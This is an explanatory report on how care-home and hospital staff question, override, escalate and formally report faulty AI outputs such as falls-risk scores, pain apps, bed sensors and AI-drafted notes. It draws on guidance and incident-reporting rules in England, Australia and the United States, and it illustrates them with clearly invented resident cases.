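# How staff in care facilities query, override and escalate AI recommendations

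## What it means to query or override an AI output in a care facility

Nursing homes, residential aged care homes and hospitals use software that estimates who is likely to fall, warns about harmful drug interactions, or drafts notes. Sometimes the software is wrong, and a care worker or nurse who knows the resident notices. What that worker can do depends on their role, their employer's procedures and, with some systems, whether the software lets users change the result.

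In this report, an AI output is any score, alert, classification, recommendation or drafted text that software gives to staff. Many outputs come from clinical decision support systems, which is software that gives staff predictions, alerts or recommendations about a person's care. These systems may use machine learning, which derives predictions from patterns in past records, or fixed rules written by people, and many products combine the two. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, which in care facilities is usually the care provider.

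### The kinds of AI output

*Development of a Predictive Dashboard With Prescriptive Decision Support for Falls Prevention* (Silva, Wabe and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk score dashboard designed with a provider running 24 aged care homes in Sydney. A statistical model uses each resident's medicines, past falls, diagnoses and mobility to recalculate their chance of a fall every 24 hours. Staff see the risk as a stage from 1 to 4, coloured from green to red. Below it, they see suggestions generated by fixed rules, such as reviewing drugs that raise the risk of falling. Managers see whole homes, while nurses and carers see individual residents. In the worked example, a man in stage 3 had fallen five times in a year, but staff had last completed his standard falls assessment eight months earlier, which is a fair argument for a score that updates automatically. When the paper was published,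 it was not yet known whether the dashboard prevents falls. The daily update can also be too slow, since a resident who becomes unsteady after supper keeps the old score until at least the next update.

Pain assessment tools help staff assess residents who cannot say that they are in pain. PainChek, a phone app, uses AI to look for 9 facial movements that indicate pain. A staff member then completes a checklist of 33 other signs in the voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body, and the app calculates a total score. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* draws on 2.1 million of these assessments, covering 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, so the tool is well past the pilot stage. Because most of the score comes from human observation, a nurse who distrusts it should review the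 checklist answers as well as the AI's facial analysis.

Staff who use PainChek mostly like it, with reservations. Nyangu, Dunham and colleagues (2025) surveyed a small group of volunteers, 28 care home staff, for *Care professionals' perceptions of the use of PainChek® among people living with dementia in Scotland*. About two-thirds agreed that PainChek gives accurate information, but nine, nearly a third, saw problems with it that can affect care.

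Fall detection works on a much shorter timescale than a daily score. When a bed sensor or camera detects that someone has got up or is on the floor, it alerts whoever is on shift. The alert is false if nobody has fallen or is about to fall.

Medication warnings appear when someone prescribes, checks or gives a drug. For example, when a doctor orders an antibiotic for a resident who takes the blood thinner warfarin, the software flags the risk of bleeding. Much of this software runs on fixed rules and is older than the current wave of AI. Some nursing home operators say they are still planning to use AI versions. Owen Hammond, chief executive of the US operator Cascadia Healthcare, expects clinical AI to centre on falls, drug interactions and residents who are lonely or depressed, according to Skilled Nursing News' *'Pressure Release Valve'* (2026). His company was still working out which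 tools were useful.

Drafted notes are text that software writes for staff to correct and sign. The best-documented examples come from hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* describes software that turns a recording of a clinical encounter into a structured note. The danger from errors develops slowly, because a wrong sentence that nobody corrects becomes part of the record and the next shift reads it as fact.

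The last kind of output concerns the funding and length of care. nH Predict estimates how long a US patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital, and an Australian algorithm sorts older people for publicly funded care at home. Such outputs can determine what care a person gets without bedside staff acting on them.

### How many homes use them

Nobody has a good count of how many care facilities use AI. The best US figure comes from *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* (Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues, 2025), which used the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. In 2025, 4.5% of nursing and residential care firms reported using AI, up from 3.1% in 2023. Across health care, the figure was 8.3%.

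The 4.5% is probably too low for today. At the time, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It widened the question to any business function in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026), and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) then put use across all US businesses at 17% to 20%. Nursing homes may lag behind the rest of health care partly because they lack funding to modernise their IT, according to Scott Code of LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged care providers, in Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Homes Lag Other Health Care Settings in AI Adoption* (2025).

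In England, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) reports that 43% of 1,085 providers used monitoring equipment with sensors, such as falls technology, and 53% used electronic medicine records. AI outputs would appear in these systems, but the survey did not ask about AI, and only a third of respondents were residential providers. By contrast, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Hospitals' wider use of AI is one reason they have a fuller record of staff disagreeing with software.

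### Four things a worker can do

People use "override" loosely for any kind of disagreement. It helps to keep four actions apart, because they change different things.

| Action | What the worker does | What it changes | For whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks someone to check or explain an AI output before anyone acts on it | Nothing yet; it holds the decision open | One resident | Minutes if a colleague can answer, far longer if only the vendor can |
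| Override | Rejects or changes the output on their own authority and acts differently | The care itself | One resident | At once |
| Escalation | Passes the disputed output to someone with more authority or expertise | Who decides | One resident | As soon as that person answers and acts |
| Incident report | Makes a formal record of an event that harmed, or could have harmed, a person in care | What the organisation knows, and perhaps later its procedures or software | Mostly later residents | Usually too slow to help tonight |

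If the resident who became unsteady after supper still has a low score, the care worker can query it by asking the nurse why it is low. The nurse can look into this only if the system shows more than a number. The Sydney design helps because it shows the medicines and past falls alongside the score. In *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, a review of hospital research, Fernandes, Shinners and colleagues (2026) identify difficulty interpreting AI outputs as a limit on whether nurses adopt AI. Confidence matters too, and Social Care Wales, which supports the care workforce in Wales, found that 41% of staff had low or no confidence in understanding and using AI.

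Meanwhile the care worker starts looking in on the resident every half hour, whatever the score. This is an override, even though nobody pressed a button. The nurse suspects a new sleeping tablet and disagrees with the score's rating of the resident as safe. The nurse escalates the dispute by phoning the doctor, because only a prescriber can stop the drug.

None of this corrects the software, so the next shift may well see the same reassuring colour on the same screen. If the resident falls, staff file an incident report. If someone catches the faulty score before it reaches or harms anyone, that is a near miss. Reports are slow, except in the Sydney model, where past fall incidents are among the inputs and a fall that nobody records is also missing from the next day's score. In that design, filing an incident report is partly a way to correct the AI output for the same resident.

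### Who is in the building at two in the morning

Care workers, also called care assistants, nursing assistants or personal carers, do most of the work of washing, dressing, feeding and moving residents, and see them more than anyone else. Nurses assess residents, give medicines and supervise. Managers run the home and answer for it to the owner and the regulator. Doctors and pharmacists mostly visit or advise by phone. The mix of staff varies a good deal. *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection* notes that care assistants staff UK care homes. The term "care home" covers both nursing homes and residential homes, and residential homes may have no nurse on site at any hour.

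A hospital doctor who thinks a warning is wrong has the authority and means to examine the patient, order a blood test, change the treatment and record why, and has colleagues nearby. A care worker on a night shift has a good chance of being the first to notice a wrong output but can do almost none of this. Changing a medicine or ordering a test is outside the role. The resident's doctor is at home and might not be able to see the output anyway. *Simple but complex*, a study of what health professionals want from a falls dashboard, notes that little research exists on how doctors and others access information inside Australian aged care homes, and that records pass between settings on paper, electronically or both.

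Escalation matters more in a nursing home than in a hospital, and it also fails more easily there. *Implementing an intervention to facilitate early detection of deterioration in aged care residents*, which evaluates a trial in Australian homes, describes a case that did not involve AI. A manager recalls a nurse ringing late at night about sending a resident to hospital. The manager tried to work out whether the home could do anything instead, but heard phones ringing and people yelling behind the short-staffed nurse, and said to call the ambulance. The nurse had reached someone with the authority to decide, but the decision was based on staffing and hardly considered the clinical question. One response to short staffing is to provide nurses remotely. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) reports that a virtual nursing pilot for 30 homes began in March 2025, and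 that staff shortages were one of the grounds for taking part.

Care workers also tend to have more authority to add precautions than to remove them. They rarely need permission to treat a "low risk" resident as high risk by looking in more often or staying in the room, but treating a "high risk" resident as low risk means switching off an alarm or skipping a check that the care plan requires. A procedure that states only that "staff may override" omits what a night worker most needs to know, which is whether they may remove precautions as well as add them.

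### Free, permission-bound and locked

Staff can override some outputs freely. They can disregard the falls score, since nothing in the design that Silva and colleagues describe forces a nurse to follow it, and they can change a drafted note if the system lets its author edit it before signing. Other overrides need permission. A worker can start one, but it takes effect only when a nurse, doctor, pharmacist or manager agrees. Silencing a resident's bed alarm for the night would typically require this agreement.

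A locked output is one that the staff member using the system cannot change. For example, the business-technology site ADAPT reports that clinicians have been unable to override the algorithm in Australia's home care assessment, even when they believed the result was wrong. Staff can still query a locked output, escalate it or file a report. They can also give the resident more attention than the output implies, but only within the hours that the funding covers.

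The same output can fall into different categories for different people. For example, a doctor may be able to dismiss a drug warning on the spot, while a nurse needs the doctor's approval and the care worker handing over the tablets cannot dismiss it. Asking whether a system allows overrides is therefore not much use without also asking who can make them.

Chatbots that staff open on their own phones fall outside this scheme. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support as Correlates of Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Among Practicing Nurses* distinguishes systems that an organisation selects and manages from general tools such as ChatGPT, which any nurse can use on their own initiative. A nurse can ignore a chatbot's answer, but because no deployer chose the tool, the home may have nobody responsible for taking complaints about it.

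### Ignoring too much and believing too much

Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after too many false or unhelpful ones. *Nurses as guardians of time*, a paper on the nursing of older people, lists it among the side effects of predictive systems whose alerts are excessive or give nurses little to act on. Even a decent device can easily produce too many false alerts. The 24 Sydney homes recorded 6,268 falls in 2021, or about five a week in each home, and averaged about 83 residents per home on any given day. Suppose one of them installed a sensor that caught every fall and raised a false alert for only one resident in twenty each day. Staff would get about five real alerts a week and 29 false ones, so roughly six in seven alerts would be false.

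Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence. For example, a carer sees a resident wince while being turned but records "no pain" because the app returned that result. Outputs can also mislead in ways that take some knowledge of care to spot. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Quality of Care in Nursing Homes* (Mileski, Mendoza Torres and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 studies, mentions movement detection that registers a resident as having moved when the vulnerable skin is still bearing the weight. The sensor is correct about the movement, but the resident is still at risk of a pressure sore, and staff can only find this out by looking.

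Any process for disputing outputs has to keep staff from both accepting wrong outputs and dismissing alerts unread, but preventing one makes the other more likely. If staff can dismiss an alert with one tap, they can easily reject a wrong output, but they can just as easily clear the thirtieth alert of the week without reading it. Requiring a typed reason or a second signature slows that down, but on a night shift with one nurse for the whole building, it also makes agreeing with the software the easiest option.

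## Written procedures for questioning an AI output

A care facility writing a procedure has to decide how hard it should be for staff to disagree with the software. Since 2009, England has had a safety standard for organisations that deploy health software, and health bodies in Australia and the United States have published guidance on AI since 2025. These documents were written mainly for hospitals and clinics. A nursing home that adopts any of them still has to decide whom a night worker should ring, and how soon.

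### Safety work before the software goes live

England's standard, DCB0160, applies to organisations that deploy and use health software. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. An organisation that follows DCB0160 appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who is responsible for the safety work on its software. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists how the software could contribute to harm, what might cause each hazard, and what the organisation does to reduce the risk. The organisation uses the log in its safety case, where it argues, with evidence, that the software is safe enough to use in its own setting.

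The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* lists the adopter's tasks, which include thinking through how staff will use the product, checking that the developer complies with DCB0129, and assessing the clinical risks. An organisation should not adopt a product that falls short. It can build on the manufacturer's safety documents, which, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, it can request and should receive.

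The hazard log bears on overrides, although it doesn't directly help a nurse during a night shift. For a falls score that updates once a day, the log might list the hazard "score stays low after a sudden change in the resident" and the measure "staff reassess the resident and act on what they find". The safety case then depends on staff knowing that they can override the score and having time to do it. If night staff have never heard of the rule, the measure doesn't exist in practice, and the safety officer has a reason to reopen the file.

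NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) lists the standard as active and in effect since 1 July 2018. Organisations must "have regard to" it, which means taking it seriously and having a good reason to depart from it. A change in the law in July 2025 strengthened the duty for such standards to "must comply", and another in February 2026 extended it to IT suppliers. However, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the weaker duty still applies to the existing versions, and the new powers are likely to come in with future revisions. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* describes monitoring by adopters as "legally required" under DCB0160, which suggests a stronger duty. NHS England's account is safer to rely on because NHS England publishes the standard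 and sets out the statutes one by one.

DCB0160 formally applies to care homes. NHS England names social care providers among the organisations it covers, and the official listing includes adult social care in the scope. But the listing gives the care settings as community health, hospital, maternity, mental health and urgent care, and describes the standard as applying to "health organisations". A care home manager who looked it up could easily conclude that it didn't apply to care homes.

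NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and participants consistently considered the mechanisms for checking compliance with its current standards insufficient. All the groups identified gaps in the standards' scope, including in AI governance, and NHS England accepts that the standards do not adequately address AI. Its consultation on revising them had a closing date of 11 September 2026.

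Two NHS trusts' policies give some idea of how organisations apply the standard. Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023) applies to all staff, volunteers and contractors, including those in prison services, although the trust addresses it to the people responsible for the safety of its systems. The policy of RDaSH, the trust for Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber, is more relevant to AI outputs because the trust includes clinical decision support in its process for developing safety cases. RDaSH also has a Digital Transformation Group to keep this process up to date. A home with 40 beds has no such group and would probably need to share a clinical safety officer with other homes.

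The closest American counterpart is voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals and other care organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The Coalition for Health AI (2025) announced it in September 2025 as a first instalment. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, recommends a governance structure that includes at least one designated person with suitable technical expertise, and regular updates to the board. It also recommends basing monitoring on how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performs badly. By that test, a home should check a falls score more often than scheduling software. The guidance also includes a process for reporting errors to leadership and vendors. A summary in the medical journal JAMA, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), also lists role-specific training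 and written guidance on each tool, both of which matter for overrides.

The advice to use existing quality and safety structures where possible may help small operators most. US nursing homes already have quality committees, and making AI a standing item on their agendas is more realistic than creating a new AI board.

### What the guidance expects of clinicians

The most practical instructions for individual clinicians are in the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025). The Commission, a national agency, asks clinicians to treat AI as decision support and to investigate further if an output contradicts their clinical intuition. They should review outputs promptly, ideally while still with the patient, correct any errors, and record what they did about each alert. If they identify a risk, near miss or harm, they should escalate it immediately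 within the organisation and contact the patient to decide what to do next.

The Commission also distinguishes two errors that automation bias can cause. A clinician may act on a wrong recommendation, or may fail to act because the AI missed something. The second is harder to guard against in a nursing home, because a reassuring score gives staff no reason to check on the resident. A procedure that starts with "when an alert appears" would not cover this error, so it has to start with the resident's condition instead.

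*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) goes further than "investigate" and advises nurses to override AI recommendations when clinical signs contradict them. The framework is a memory aid with seven principles drawn from 14 studies, 11 of them reviews of other research. The initials of the principles spell NURSE-AI, which was the framework's original name. Alqaisi and colleagues changed it after finding another publication that used the name, so the new name doesn't help nurses remember the principles.

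Whether a nurse should override or investigate first should depend on whether the risk score seems too low or too high. If the score is low but the resident looks ill, the nurse should override it at once and investigate afterwards, since a mistaken override would lead to some extra checks. If the score is high but the resident looks fine, the nurse should investigate before removing any protection, because people at high risk of falling often look fine until they stand up. Alqaisi and colleagues advise nurses to consider independent verification in higher-risk situations, but they do not distinguish between these two cases.

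There is little evidence for the framework so far. A panel of 31 nursing and health professionals, at least 24 of them in Jordan, rated how relevant each principle was. On average, 78% rated a principle relevant, below the study's 90% threshold. The principle on human oversight, which contains the override advice, scored highest, with 29 of 31 rating it relevant, but this is unsurprising because few nurses would oppose it. Nobody has yet tested whether the framework changes what nurses do or makes patients safer.

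The American Nurses Association's *Consensus findings from the AI in Nursing Practice Think Tank* came out of a meeting of nursing leaders and other experts on 22 April 2026. The association lists unclear accountability and a lack of nursing-specific standards for using AI at the bedside among the main risks. Its proposed next steps include nurse-led guardrails and a "playbook", so the practical instructions are still to come. According to Pennic's (2026) summary, *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, the report makes nurses the final authority in all care decisions.

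This makes more sense as a rule about software, meaning that no AI output may overrule a nurse. Taken literally, it can't work in a nursing home, because a nurse has no authority to stop a prescribed drug, and residents and their families have a say too.

The Australian Commission considers clinicians accountable for every AI output that informs their decisions or records. According to Pennic, the American report calls the division of liability between nurse, institution and developer dangerously ambiguous. Alqaisi and colleagues want organisations to ensure that nurses are not solely accountable for the system's limits. Their position is the fairest of the three, because nurses often cannot check the calculation behind a score.

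Neither the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Pragmatic Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance for clinicians* nor NAVIGATE-AI contains instructions for care workers. The Australian guide is intended for doctors, nurses and other health professionals in general practice, private practice, community health or hospitals. It does not list aged care, although a nurse there could follow it without much trouble.

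### The parts of a usable procedure

A home can assemble a procedure from this guidance but has to supply several parts itself. In the table, "inference" marks points drawn from how care homes work, with no published source cited here.

| Part | What the procedure should state | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop and check | When an output contradicts what staff see in the resident, and before anyone removes a precaution because of an output | First half: Australian Commission and Alqaisi and colleagues. Second half: inference |
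| Who may override | Any worker may add a precaution. A nurse, doctor or manager must agree before anyone removes one | Inference. Alqaisi and colleagues recommend override procedures but do not divide the power by role |
| Whom to call, and within what time | A named role on every shift, a time limit for an answer, and what to do if none comes | Inference, except that the Australian Commission asks for immediate escalation of risks, near misses and harm |
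| What to record | The output, what staff observed and what they did | Recording the action: Australian Commission. Documenting decisions that involve AI: Alqaisi and colleagues. The rest: inference |
| Who can switch the tool off | A manager whom staff can reach at any hour, and what replaces the tool meanwhile | Inference. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend a designated lead for AI |
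| What staff hear back | An answer to the person who raised the problem, by a set date | Inference. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend feedback channels with vendors |

The time limit should depend on the resident. Staff can wait an hour to settle a disputed falls score if someone stays near the resident, but they cannot wait that long when a resident is hard to wake. Procedures also need to let staff bypass the next person in the chain of command, who may be asleep, busy or wrong. At a minimum, the procedures should state clearly that nobody needs a manager's permission to call an ambulance.

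A bed sensor with too many false alerts still catches some real falls, so turning it off without arranging extra checks could leave residents worse off. Some software is part of the electronic care record, and only the vendor can disable it. In that case, the manager can tell every shift to disregard the output and make sure agency staff are told too.

Feedback to staff who report errors is the easiest part of a procedure to leave out. The Australian Commission encourages clinicians to discuss AI performance in governance forums, but these suit daytime staff, and a care worker on permanent nights is unlikely to attend. If she reports three wrong scores and hears nothing back, she'll probably stop reporting them, and the manager may take the lack of reports as a sign that the software has improved.

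### What goes in an override record

When staff override an AI output, the next shift needs to know how to look after the resident, and the person who manages the software needs to know how the output went wrong. Care notes can inform the next shift, but searching hundreds of residents' notes for software faults is impractical, so the home also needs an override log. Preferably, the log is filled in automatically from the care note, since tired staff are unlikely to write everything twice.

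The record should give the time and the output exactly as it appeared on the screen, because outputs change. On the Sydney falls dashboard, the score that the nurse rejected may be gone by the next morning. The Australian Commission also warns that updates to AI tools may not be obvious to users, and an exact time lets the vendor work out which version was running.

The worker then records what she saw, what she did instead, whom she told and when they answered. The record also needs a time for someone to review the override. Without one, half-hourly checks that a nurse ordered may continue for months, or may lapse at the first change of shift because nobody knows whether they still apply.

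Procedures can again require different amounts of writing depending on whether a worker is adding or removing a precaution. A worker who adds one should act first and fill in the record once the resident is safe, while a worker who wants to remove one should first give the reason and get the second person's agreement. This slows down the change that could do the most harm if made carelessly, and keeps it easy to add a precaution.

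Alqaisi and colleagues recommend that organisations track overrides, near misses and signs of alert fatigue. But the number of overrides alone can mislead. Twelve overrides in a month are alarming if the tool produced 15 outputs but trivial if it produced 3,000. A falling count might mean that the software has improved or that staff have stopped questioning it. To tell which, the manager has to review some outputs that staff accepted and check whether they should have.

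### Correcting drafted notes

AI-drafted notes need a different procedure because they give staff no alert to dismiss or score to dispute. The software produces fluent text, and the main safeguard is a careful reading by someone who was in the room. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) covers ambient scribes, which record and summarise consultations. These tools can invent a diagnosis, add or omit steps in a treatment plan, or confuse "medication" with "mediation". They can also produce different summaries from the same recording, so a clinician who has checked last week's notes can't assume that this week's are right.

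The Commission asks clinicians to check each draft for invented content, missing information, over-summarising and bias related to the patient's characteristics, ideally as soon as the conversation ends. Missing information is the hardest to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. For example, a visiting doctor might say to stop a resident's water tablet if she gets dizzy again, and the draft might read "stop water tablet". Only someone who heard the conversation is likely to notice that the draft leaves out the dizziness. This is a good reason not to let a colleague who wasn't there sign the note.

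AI-generated text is much harder to correct after the note is signed. The Commission warns that such text may end up in records shared with other organisations and clinicians. In a care home, a wrong sentence can pass from the note to the care plan, then to the handover sheet and the letter that goes with the resident to hospital. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety* quotes an Australian health department document that raises the same concern about data in national health records. According to that document, quality assurance relies on clinicians reviewing the text before they upload it.

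The procedure therefore needs steps for correcting a signed note that an override doesn't require. The author should add a dated correction and leave the original readable, because other people may have acted on it. Someone then has to find and correct any documents that repeat the error, and tell anyone outside the home who received a copy. The Commission also wants a label on records that AI helped to create, which makes this search easier. The correction steps are an inference from ordinary record-keeping, since the Commission concentrates on catching errors before the note is final.

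The home also has to decide which drafting errors staff should report as incidents. The Commission asks clinicians to report near misses caused by a scribe, and to keep notes of good and bad summaries for review meetings. Strictly speaking, every mistake that a nurse corrects before signing is a near miss, but staff would soon stop filing reports if they had to write one for every correction. A workable rule would be to report errors that could have changed someone's care, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy, and keep a tally of the rest.

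The Commission advises that a scribe may count as a medical device, and so come under stricter regulation, if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment that nobody mentioned. Staff should treat such a suggestion as a recommendation, not a record of what was said, and remove it from the note unless a clinician with the authority to do so has considered it and agrees.

Some guidance on AI scribes also does not cover private nursing homes. Safer Care Victoria (2025), the state's health quality agency, limits its advice to clinical documents for the records of public health services and excludes recordings of operational staff meetings. A shift handover in a nursing home often covers both clinical and operational matters, so a home that records handovers needs its own rule about which parts may enter a resident's record.

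### An illustration: the drowsy resident

In this invented example, a care worker tells the nurse at 21:40 that Mrs Reid, 86, keeps falling asleep mid-sentence. The home's software, which estimates each resident's risk of becoming acutely ill, rates hers as "low".

The nurse goes to look. Mrs Reid opens her eyes when spoken to and then drifts off again, and she is breathing more slowly than usual. At this hour she is normally alert and watching television. The medicines chart shows that a doctor started her on a strong painkiller patch the day before. The nurse doesn't know whether the patch is the cause, but she can reject the score without knowing. She asks the care worker to stay in the room and rings the out-of-hours doctor at 21:50. If there is no answer by 22:05, or if Mrs Reid becomes harder to wake, she will call an ambulance.

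The doctor rings back at 21:58, tells the nurse to remove the patch, and asks for checks every 15 minutes because the drug will stay in the body for hours. The nurse fills in the override record only after that.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output on screen | 21:45, acute illness risk "low", last updated 14:00 |
| What staff saw | Wakes to voice, then drifts off. New this evening. Breathing slower than usual |
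| Action | Treated as high risk. Care worker stayed with her. Patch removed on doctor's instruction |
| Whom the nurse told | Out-of-hours doctor, rang 21:50, answered 21:58 |
| Next review | Doctor's visit, 09:00 |
| Suspected fault | Score may not include the new patch |

The nurse also enters Mrs Reid's new observations into the software, and the rating changes to "high" within minutes. The tool will appear to have got it right to anyone who looks at the screen the next morning, so the record is the only evidence that its earlier rating was wrong.

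By breakfast Mrs Reid is awake and cross about the noise. The manager reads the record, confirms with the doctor how long the checks should continue, and then finds out why the score was wrong. The software imports changes to medicines only once a day, and the patch missed the last import. The manager files an incident report, treating the wrong score as a near miss and the effect of the patch on Mrs Reid as a separate medication event. She also looks for other residents in the same position and finds two who started sedating drugs that week. A nurse checks both before lunch.

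The manager decides to leave the tool on, because the fault has a clear cause and staff can work around it. She tells every shift to ignore a "low" rating for 48 hours after any change of medicine, adds the fault to the hazard log, and asks the vendor for more frequent imports. She then tells the nurse and the care worker what she found. If Mrs Reid had only slept badly the night before, the override would have required a phone call and an evening of extra checks, and the manager should still have judged it right.

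## When an AI problem becomes a clinical incident report

In the invented case of Mrs Reid, the nurse wrote an override record and the manager later filed an incident report about the same wrong score. Busy staff may reasonably wonder why one event needs two documents.

The nurse writes the override record before going home, for the next shift and whoever manages the software. The incident report is for people who weren't there, such as the quality manager, the owner and sometimes a regulator. They need to work out what went wrong and whether it could happen to another resident. A home sets its own deadline for internal reports. If it must also report the event to a regulator, the law sets that deadline, which can be as short as 24 hours.

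Staff need an override record if someone rejected or changed an AI output. They need an incident report if the event harmed a person in care or could have. An event can require both documents, only one, or neither, as four invented examples show.

### Four events in one home

Suppose a bed sensor signals at night that a resident has got up, but a care worker finds him asleep and clears the alarm. She has overridden an AI output, and the sensor's log is probably a sufficient record of that. Nobody was in danger, so there is no incident to report. There would be one if the alarm drew her away from another resident who then fell, or if alert fatigue led staff to stop believing the sensor. Alert fatigue warrants a single incident report about the sensor itself, because dozens of reports about individual alarms would make the overall problem harder to see.

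Note-drafting software records Mrs Okafor's 4 units of insulin as 40, and the nurse corrects the draft before signing it. The correction is an override. The event is also a near miss, because 40 units could have killed her, and it needs an incident report because the next nurse may not notice the extra zero. The nurse should save a copy of the wrong draft before correcting it, since the correction may erase the evidence.

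Mrs Lindqvist starts a sedative, but her falls score stays green. Staff rely on the score and skip the extra checks they would normally make after such a change. At 05:00 she falls and breaks her hip. This event needs an incident report but won't appear in the override log, because nobody disagreed with the score.

The investigation also has to establish whether the score was wrong. If the software correctly gives 20 residents a one-in-twenty chance of falling, on average one of them will fall, and that fall isn't evidence of a fault. Mrs Lindqvist's score was faulty because it left out the sedative, and an investigator can discover this only by checking what information the software used.

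Mr Doyle's high score is correct, but he hates his bed alarm, so the nurse agrees to switch it off for one night and has staff look in every hour. He falls between two checks and cuts his head badly. Staff now need an incident report as well as the override record. The override record is especially valuable here because it shows what the nurse knew, and why she decided as she did, before anyone knew he would fall. Her decision may well have been reasonable, since he wanted to sleep and she arranged other checks. If the home treats every injury after an override as misconduct, staff will learn to go along with the software, and more residents will end up like Mrs Lindqvist.

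### One broken hip, three countries

The home may also have to report Mrs Lindqvist's broken hip to outside organisations. These vary by country and, for some schemes, by whether the software is legally a medical device.

| Scheme | Must a care home report? | Deadline | Where staff can mention the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious Incident Response Scheme, Australia | Yes, for eight types of incident | 24 hours or 30 days, depending mainly on severity | Free text |
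| Notification to the Care Quality Commission, England | Yes, for deaths, serious injuries and some other events | Without delay | Account of the event |
| Learn from Patient Safety Events, England | Generally not, if the home is private | As soon as possible | Account of the event |
| Yellow Card, United Kingdom | No | None for care staff | Name of the device and account of the problem |
| Device report under Food and Drug Administration rules, United States | Yes, for deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have contributed to | 10 working days | Name of the device and account of the event |
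| Report to a patient safety organisation, United States | No | None | Depends on the organisation's form |

### Australia

Neglect is one of the eight types of incident that Australian providers must report to the aged care regulator, but a fall in itself is not. According to the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Reportable incidents and SIRS*, neglect includes care that exposes an older person to a risk of serious injury, and any significant failure to deliver care. Mrs Lindqvist's home would probably have to report her fall as neglect, because staff skipped checks she needed. The wrong score may help explain the failure, but it wouldn't excuse the home from reporting it, because the definition concerns the care she received.

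Since a broken hip needs a doctor, this would be a Priority 1 incident. The home must report it within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and has another five days to supply any details it didn't have at first. Priority 1 covers injuries that need treatment from a doctor, nurse practitioner, registered nurse, psychologist or social worker, and some other events, such as an unexpected death that resulted from the provider's care. All other reportable incidents are Priority 2 and must be reported within 30 days.

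The rules are less clear about events that could have caused harm but didn't. Until November 2025, Priority 1 included incidents that could reasonably have been expected to cause an injury needing treatment. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission has since dropped those words, and its guide now puts such incidents under Priority 2. But another of its pages describes Priority 2 as covering incidents that caused harm, and the reporting form still has the old wording beside its Priority 1 option. A home in doubt should ask the Commission. The insulin error would probably stay in the home's own incident system, because the nurse caught it before it affected anyone's care.

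Providers use the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Serious Incident Response Scheme (SIRS) Notice* form when the online portal is unavailable. The form has no field for AI, software or faulty equipment as a cause, but for a report of neglect it has fields for the name and date of birth of the "subject of allegation". If that person is not a resident, the manager can choose from staff member, subcontractor, family or friend, unknown, or other. A nurse who trusted a wrong score could therefore be recorded as the only cause, unless the manager explains the software's role in the free text. The best place for this explanation is probably the question about preventing a recurrence, where the prompts cover root causes, similar risks and near misses.

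The home also owes Mrs Lindqvist an explanation. According to the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's August 2026 presentation, *Incident reporting in context*, when something goes wrong providers must apologise, find out what happened and why, and explain it to the older person in a way they understand. After an AI fault, often only the vendor can explain why the output was wrong, so homes should settle in the contract how quickly the vendor must answer questions about a fault.

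One of the presentation's scenarios, which doesn't involve AI, is about a resident whose pressure injury worsened after staff failed to follow the wound chart. Four other people had developed pressure injuries in the previous month, and staff hadn't followed the chart in three of those cases either. The incidents involved different workers. A software fault could easily produce the same pattern, because it affects everyone who relies on the output, and an investigation that focused on one worker's conduct would probably miss it.

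Workers who think the home's response is inadequate, such as a night worker whose manager treats a dangerous score as an IT complaint, can contact the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission directly. The Aged Care Act 2024 protects people who disclose reportable incidents.

### England

In England, *The Care Quality Commission (Registration) Regulations 2009* require the home to notify the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health and social care regulator, of certain injuries "without delay". These include injuries that a health professional reasonably believes have impaired someone's movement, senses or intellect. A broken hip would usually qualify. Failing to notify is an offence, and CQC's *Regulations for service providers and managers* states that CQC can prosecute without first serving a warning notice.

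CQC's *Notifications*, guidance last updated in March 2024, requires providers to report a medicine error only if it causes a notifiable event, such as a death or serious injury. They must then make clear that the error was a known or possible cause. This rule would suit AI faults well, but the guidance has no equivalent for software. A manager can still follow the same approach, for example by writing in the notification that staff relied on a falls score that left out a new sedative.

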